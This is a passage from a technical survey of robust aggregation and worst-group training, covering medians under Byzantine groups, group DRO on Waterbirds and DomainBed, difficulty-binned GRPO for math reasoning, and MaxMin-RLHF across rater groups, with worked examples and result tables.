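The trimmed mean has a similar limit. *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* (2026) shows that if the analyst trims at least as many values from each end as there are bad groups, any bad value that remains lies between the smallest and largest honest values. Among hospitals like A and B, a false second coefficient of 3 could remain, because A honestly reports 3.

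Some methods reduce disagreement among honest groups by averaging small sets of groups before taking a median. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) notes that this averaging can lower the breakdown point. If 21 groups are averaged in seven sets of three, four bad groups in different sets can corrupt four of the seven averages and so control the median. Without the averaging, it would take eleven bad groups to control the median.

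A median also ignores honest minorities, which is the more basic problem. Suppose eleven hospitals are like A and ten are like B. The coordinate-wise and geometric medians both equal A's coefficients, (1, 3), whose explained variance is −8 in the ten hospitals like B. The mean's explained variance there is −1.47, while the maximin effect's is 1 in every hospital. If one hospital changed from A's type to B's, both medians would jump to B's coefficients, (1, 0).

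With more than two kinds of hospital, the geometric median may be a compromise that matches none of them. *SpectralKrum* (2025) describes this drawback for honest groups that form clusters. The coordinate-wise median can even fall outside the convex hull of the hospitals' coefficients. If three hospitals have coefficients (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), this median is zero for every input, while the maximin effect gives each input a coefficient of one third and explains a variance of one third in every hospital.

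The reported coefficients alone cannot show whether a dissenting group is hostile, mistaken or really different from the others. A median treats the group's estimate as an error, while maximin aggregation treats the group as one that needs protection. If the analyst has a trustworthy sample of outcomes from that group, it can help show whether the reported model is false, because a false model should predict those outcomes badly.

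Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Inference for Federated Meta-Learning*, explicitly target the parameter that most sites share. Their intervals remain valid while allowing for uncertainty about which sites share it. An expert who believes that more than 80% of the sites agree can use that stronger assumption instead. If no majority exists, they suggest targeting the largest cluster of similar sites or using a worst-group model. The worst-group option again lets one faulty site weaken the result, so it suits sites whose data the analyst has already checked.

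## Does worst-group training help neural networks and language models?

Maximin aggregation computes its weights once, from trained models, whereas group DRO updates the groups' weights throughout training. Group DRO is mainly used for neural networks, where a small group rarely has enough data to train its own network.

### Raising the weight of the worst group

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, set out the version of the algorithm that later papers build on. Let θ be the network's parameters and L_g(θ) its average loss in group g. Group DRO looks for the θ that minimizes

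max over q of (sum of q_g·L_g(θ)),

where the weights q_g are non-negative and sum to one. This maximum is the loss in the worst group. Training alternates between two updates:

1. Multiply each weight q_g by exp(η·L_g(θ)), then divide all the weights by their sum.
2. Replace θ by θ − s·(sum of q_g·∇L_g(θ)), where ∇L_g is the gradient of group g's loss.

The constants η and s set the size of the steps, and in practice the losses come from small random batches.

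Suppose two hospitals, A and B, each have a single input of variance 1 and a noise variance of 1, but the true coefficient is 3 in A and 1 in B. If the model's coefficient β is 1.5, its squared error is 3.25 in A and 1.25 in B. With equal starting weights and η = 0.5, the multipliers are 5.08 and 1.87, so the weights become 0.73 and 0.27. The gradients are −3 and 1, and their weighted sum is −1.92. With s = 0.1, β rises to 1.69, compared with 1.60 under equal weights. Further steps move β towards 2, where the two errors are equal.

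Sagawa and colleagues prove that, for convex losses, the worst-group loss of the averaged parameters approaches its minimum at a rate of 1/√T over T steps. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, whose losses are not convex. The extra computation for worst-group training takes less than 5% of the training time.

An analyst who had only the coefficients, 3 and 1, could also find β = 2 without the patients' data. Group DRO, like other joint training, needs that data, but a small group can benefit from what the shared network learns from a large one. Magging's weights set how much each model contributes to a prediction, whereas group DRO's set how much each group's errors count during training.

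Sagawa and colleagues prove that for convex losses, some fixed set of group weights would let an analyst minimize the worst-group loss by ordinary training on the weighted average. For neural networks, such weights may not exist. In a simplified version of their counterexample, there are only three candidate networks, and their losses in two groups are (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (1, 0). The second network has the lowest worst-group loss. But whatever the weights, one of the other two has a weighted average loss of at most 0.5, so training with fixed weights never selects the second.

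### Networks that fit every training example

Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on three classification tasks in which a misleading clue usually matches the right answer. Each group is one combination of clue and answer. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear in front of water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training photographs show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the task is to recognize blond hair, and few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, words such as "never" usually accompany a contradiction.

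With standard settings, pooled training classified at least 99.9% of the training examples correctly even in the worst group, but its worst-group accuracy on test data was only 60.0%, 41.1% and 65.7% on the three tasks. Group DRO did no better on CelebA and hardly better on MultiNLI. A network that fits every training example has almost no loss in any group, so it nearly minimizes the average and the maximum at once, and reweighting has nothing left to act on. The errors in rare groups came from overfitting. (On Waterbirds, group DRO did reach 76.9%, so the failure was not complete.)

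Much stronger regularization changed this. With early stopping, for example, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 25.0% for pooled training and 88.3% for group DRO. Under pooled training, a network that can no longer fit all the data loses accuracy on the rare groups first.

That comparison exaggerates the benefit, because early stopping hurt pooled training. Sagawa and colleagues also tuned each method separately and included a third method that samples every group equally often. The table gives average and worst-group accuracy in percent.

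| Dataset | Pooled training | Equal weight per group | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0 / 63.7 | 95.1 / 88.0 | 93.5 / 91.4 |
| CelebA | 94.9 / 47.8 | 92.9 / 83.3 | 92.9 / 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 82.8 / 66.4 | 81.2 / 64.8 | 81.4 / 77.7 |

On Waterbirds and CelebA, most of the improvement comes from counting each group equally, as mean aggregation does, and the worst-case objective adds another 3 to 6 points. On MultiNLI, the whole improvement comes from the worst-case objective.

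### Groups the network has never seen

These tests use new examples from the training groups. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the minority group itself, for instance by altering which bird species it contains. Worst-group accuracy then fell notably for most existing methods on Waterbirds, and by about 35% for one of them on CelebA.

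Performing well on entirely new groups is harder still. In 2021, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz published DomainBed, a benchmark that trains models on all groups but one and tests them on the omitted group, repeating this for each group. They gave pooled training the same tuning as the specialized methods, and it matched or beat most of them. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) and *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) still reprint its figures. The table shows average and worst-group accuracy across the omitted groups for three image benchmarks.

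| Benchmark | Pooled training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.5 / 79.3 | 84.4 / 78.3 |
| VLCS | 77.5 / 64.3 | 76.7 / 63.4 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 / 12.2 | 33.3 / 9.3 |

Group DRO is behind on both measures in all three. Its average over five benchmarks is 60.9%, against 63.3%. The gaps on PACS and VLCS are about a point, but the average gap on DomainNet is nearly eight points. DomainNet mixes photographs with quick sketches and infographics, which are very hard to classify, so group DRO may have concentrated on losses that it could not reduce much.

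Part of the difficulty is choosing which version of a network to keep. When the researchers chose using data from the omitted group, group DRO was slightly ahead on PACS, at 87.1% against 86.7%. Such data isn't available for a truly new group. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that no selection rule based only on the training groups can always pick the most accurate version. If two versions classify an image differently, a new group could consist of that image alone, and its true label could be either version's answer.

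Their experiments cover 540 training runs with five methods, including pooled training and group DRO, but their main results combine the methods. From the versions within half a point of the best accuracy on the training groups, they chose the one with the most reliable probabilities. On the two benchmarks they had not used for development, average accuracy in new groups rose by 0.2 points, which is within the noise.

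Pooled training remains a strong competitor in newer tests. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks on combinations of video, sound, text and other signals, tuning every method in the same way. The next table gives average and worst accuracy over omitted groups. The specialized method shown is the one with the highest average out of eight, which biases the comparison somewhat in its favor. The last column is for networks trained on the omitted group's own data.

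| Task | Pooled training | Best specialized method | Trained on the omitted group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in kitchens (video and sound) | 59.8 / 57.5 | 64.9 / 59.4 | 71.1 / 60.2 |
| Actions of humans, animals and cartoons (video and sound) | 68.9 / 53.4 | 71.0 / 54.8 | 92.8 / 88.5 |
| Motor faults | 69.9 / 42.3 | 78.2 / 51.1 | 99.9 / 99.8 |
| Sentiment | 65.6 / 63.9 | 66.6 / 66.3 | 75.2 / 73.6 |

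Dong and colleagues call the gains over pooled training marginal. That is fair for sentiment but not for motor faults, where the best method gains about nine points in the worst group. However, the method that ranked first on kitchen actions ranked last on motor faults. They did not test group DRO, so the most recent direct comparisons between it and pooled training are the ones described earlier, on later years and new counties. Group DRO did worse than pooled training in most of those.

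This is consistent with the results on Waterbirds, because the mixture guarantee covers a change in how often waterbirds appear on land, but not a new style of drawing.

### Patients who had different tests

Group DRO also needs a way to handle groups whose losses cannot fall further. This matters in medicine because some patients undergo fewer tests than others, which makes their outcomes harder to predict.

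An input that isn't measured can still affect the outcome and so raise the prediction error. Suppose that in hospitals C and E the outcome is x₁ + 2x₂ plus noise. The inputs are uncorrelated, and they and the noise each have variance 1. E records both inputs but C doesn't record x₂, so the lowest possible squared error is 1 in E and 5 in C. A third hospital, D, records x₂, but x₂ has no effect there, and the lowest possible error is 1.

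If the analyst fills in C's missing values with the average, zero, the model's coefficient on x₂ doesn't affect C's predictions. In D, any nonzero coefficient on x₂ adds error. So D's data, unlike C's, are a reason to keep that coefficient small. Entering C's estimate as (1, 0) would hide this difference. Magging would combine it with E's (1, 2) and return (1, 0), which would explain 4 fewer units of variance in E without improving predictions for anyone in C. If the inputs were correlated, x₁ would stand in for part of x₂, so C's coefficient on x₁ would also change. With a correlation of 0.5, it would be 2 instead of 1.

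Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, define a group as all patients with the same combination of tests. They prove that extra tests can only lower the best achievable loss or leave it unchanged, provided the model can ignore them. Raw-loss training would keep raising the weight of patients like C's, so they use regret, which they call excess loss. The weight update becomes

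q_g ← q_g·exp(η·(L_g − R_g)), followed by division by the sum,

where R_g estimates the best loss achievable in group g. They obtain R_g by cross-validation within the group and subtract a margin for uncertainty. Each group has its own first layers, which turn its particular tests into a common set of numbers, and a final part shared by all groups makes the prediction.

They tested this on NHANES, a US health survey with 17,005 adults, and on Fed-Heart, which has 920 patients from four hospitals. The table shows the worst group's accuracy (in percent) and loss.

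| Method | NHANES | Fed-Heart |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training, shared inputs only | 65.0 / 0.551 | 64.4 / 0.628 |
| Group DRO, shared inputs only | 66.5 / 0.523 | 65.9 / 0.619 |
| A separate network for each group | 60.8 / 0.596 | 74.8 / 0.572 |
| Excess-loss training, all inputs | 65.7 / 0.548 | 74.4 / 0.561 |

On NHANES, the simplest solution was to discard every input that some group lacked and use ordinary group DRO. On Fed-Heart, this was about nine percentage points less accurate than separate networks. The new method was close to the best on both datasets. On a third dataset, of breast images, its worst-group loss was 1.05, compared with 2.44 to 3.69 for three other methods that use all the inputs. Those three methods had similar or slightly higher accuracy.

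The estimate R_g is a weak point when groups are small. For the 123 patients of the Swiss hospital in Fed-Heart, the margin lowered it from 0.237 to 0.027, which probably makes the hospital's room for improvement look much larger than it is. When Konti and colleagues gave each hospital a completely different set of inputs, their method had a higher worst excess loss than separate networks. All their test patients came from groups in the training data.

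### Mathematics problems grouped by difficulty

Developers often use reinforcement learning to train language models to reason. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. In a common method called GRPO, each answer's score is its reward minus the average reward for that problem, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards. If the answers are all right or all wrong, the scores are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

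In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) replace GRPO's uniform treatment of problems with two forms of group DRO. They group problems by difficulty, tracking how often at least one of eight answers to each problem is correct and sorting the problems into ten bins by this rate. A problem changes bins as the model improves, but only after its rate crosses the boundary by some margin, so that chance results don't move it back and forth.

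The first version, Prompt-GDRO, keeps a running average of the loss in each bin and weights each bin by the exponential of that average. It uses the mean loss per problem, so a bin does not gain weight just for containing many problems.

The second, Rollout-GDRO, leaves these weights unchanged and varies how many answers the model writes per problem, keeping the average at four. Panaganti and colleagues call it a second adversary, although it is meant to help the model by making the training signal less noisy. If v_b is the noise variance of a single answer in bin b, the theoretically optimal number of answers is proportional to √v_b. For two equally common bins with v = 1 and v = 9, the optimum is two answers per problem in the first bin and six in the second, which reduces the total noise variance by 20%. In training, the method learns the allocation by trial and error.

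Panaganti and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on about 14,000 mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of test problems for which at least one of eight answers was correct.

| Model size (parameters) | GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| 4 billion | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| 8 billion | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

The gains are 5 to 7 percentage points (9% to 13% relative) for the same average number of answers in training. These results come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they may be somewhat optimistic. Panaganti and colleagues tested the two versions only separately, so it is unknown whether combining them would add their gains together.

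These figures are averages over all test problems. In a smaller study on the MATH benchmark, Prompt-GDRO also raised accuracy in the worst group from 33.9% to 39.6%, while group DRO with fixed categories reached 37.7%.

However, the gains probably do not come from prioritizing the worst group. GRPO's scores for the answers to one problem add up to zero regardless of the problem's difficulty, so, as the formulas are written, a bin's loss reflects its failure rate only indirectly. In the training runs, most of the weight moved to bins 6 to 8 on a scale from 0 to 9, which excludes both the problems that the model almost never solves and those it almost always does. Those middle problems give GRPO the most training signal, so Prompt-GDRO seems to work more as an automatic curriculum than as protection for the worst case.

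### Groups of human raters

Many tasks have no checkable answer, and developers rely on human raters who compare pairs of answers. They fit a reward model, which gives each answer y a score r(y), so that the probability of a rater preferring y to y′ is

1/(1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′)))).

They then train the language model to write answers with high scores. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

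A single reward model for all raters is a pooled fit. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), it behaves like the Borda rule, a voting method that ranks each option by how often voters prefer it to the others. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) argues that such averaging systematically neglects groups with minority preferences.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, instead fit a reward model r_u to each group of raters u and train the language model π to maximize

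min over u of (average of r_u(y) − β·KL),

where the answers y come from π, and KL measures how far π has moved from the original model. If nobody knows which rater belongs to which group, the algorithm estimates the groups from the ratings. The method combines finished reward models, as magging combines finished predictors, but it uses them to train one new model.

One group can determine the minimum. Suppose nine of ten groups give answer P a score of 0.9 and the tenth gives it 0.3, while all ten give answer Q a score of 0.35. P has the higher mean, 0.84 to 0.35, but Q has the higher minimum. Choosing Q over P raises the tenth group's score by 0.05 and lowers each of the others' by 0.55. The problem is worse if one group gives every answer a score of 0, because the minimum is then 0 for all answers and the other groups' ratings have no effect. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026)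 makes the same objection about dividing resources among people, where one person with zero welfare fixes the minimum for everyone.

The scores also have no natural zero. The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 0.5 to both of the tenth group's scores would not change its preferences. But it would raise P's minimum to 0.8 while leaving Q's at 0.35, so P would now rank higher by the minimum. P has the higher mean either way. Developers who use the minimum therefore have to put the groups' scores on a common scale first, and their choice of scale can determine which group counts as the worst off.

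Taking the minimum across groups also depends on a good reward model for the group selected. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated an experiment on film reviews in which the majority of raters liked positive texts and the minority liked short ones. MaxMin-RLHF served the two groups about equally well only when the minority supplied at least about 20% of the ratings. With fewer minority ratings, its reward model was too inaccurate. SharedRep-RLHF instead uses the whole dataset to learn the features that all groups share, and estimates only the weights on those features separately for each group. This raised the model's win rate in answer comparisons by up to 20%.

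*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) compares the mean, the minimum and an adaptive rule for combining scores from different countries. The model had to predict how people in each country answer survey questions. The adaptive rule gives more weight to countries with low past scores, much as group DRO does. A country whose running average is 0.1 lower than another's gets a coefficient 2.7 times as large. Once the countries' scores are nearly equal, the rule switches to the mean. With the rewards that worked best, all the rules produced almost equal scores across countries, though Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that these surveys may make agreement relatively easy.

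*APPA* (2026) extended the comparison to three small language models and to US demographic groups. In predicting how answers are distributed in each country, the adaptive rule had the highest average and the highest worst-group score for all three models. With Gemma-2-2B, these were 0.861 and 0.843 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across all tasks, the adaptive rule raised the worst-group score by up to 28% compared with taking the mean. Taking the minimum did better in a few cases. For the demographic groups, it gave the smallest model an average of 0.823, compared with 0.780 for the adaptive rule. On a ranking task with Llama-3.2-3B, its worst-group score was slightly higher, 0.294 against 0.285, but its average was much lower, 0.434 against 0.499.

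Training on the minimum usually gave a lower minimum than the adaptive rule did, which seems odd. Srewa and colleagues point out that training on the minimum uses only one group's score at a time, which may slow training. Another likely reason is that their version takes the lowest score separately for each question, while the evaluation first averages each group's scores over all questions. A country with the lowest score on one question can therefore determine the training reward for that question even if its average score is not low. This makes the results weak evidence against the objective of MaxMin-RLHF, which averages each group's scores before taking the minimum. The scores also measure agreement with another model's estimates of each group's opinions, not directly with the survey answers.

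Language models can also be trained with compromises between the average and the worst case. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) describes an objective that adds 1 − χ times the average group loss to χ times the largest, so that χ = 0 gives the average and χ = 1 the worst case. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) measures each group's welfare relative to the best that group could achieve, a ratio version of regret. Training a separate model for each group doesn't settle which model should answer a user who belongs to several. Training one for each combination of groups could leave most models with very few ratings, since ten overlapping groups can produce up to 1,024 combinations.
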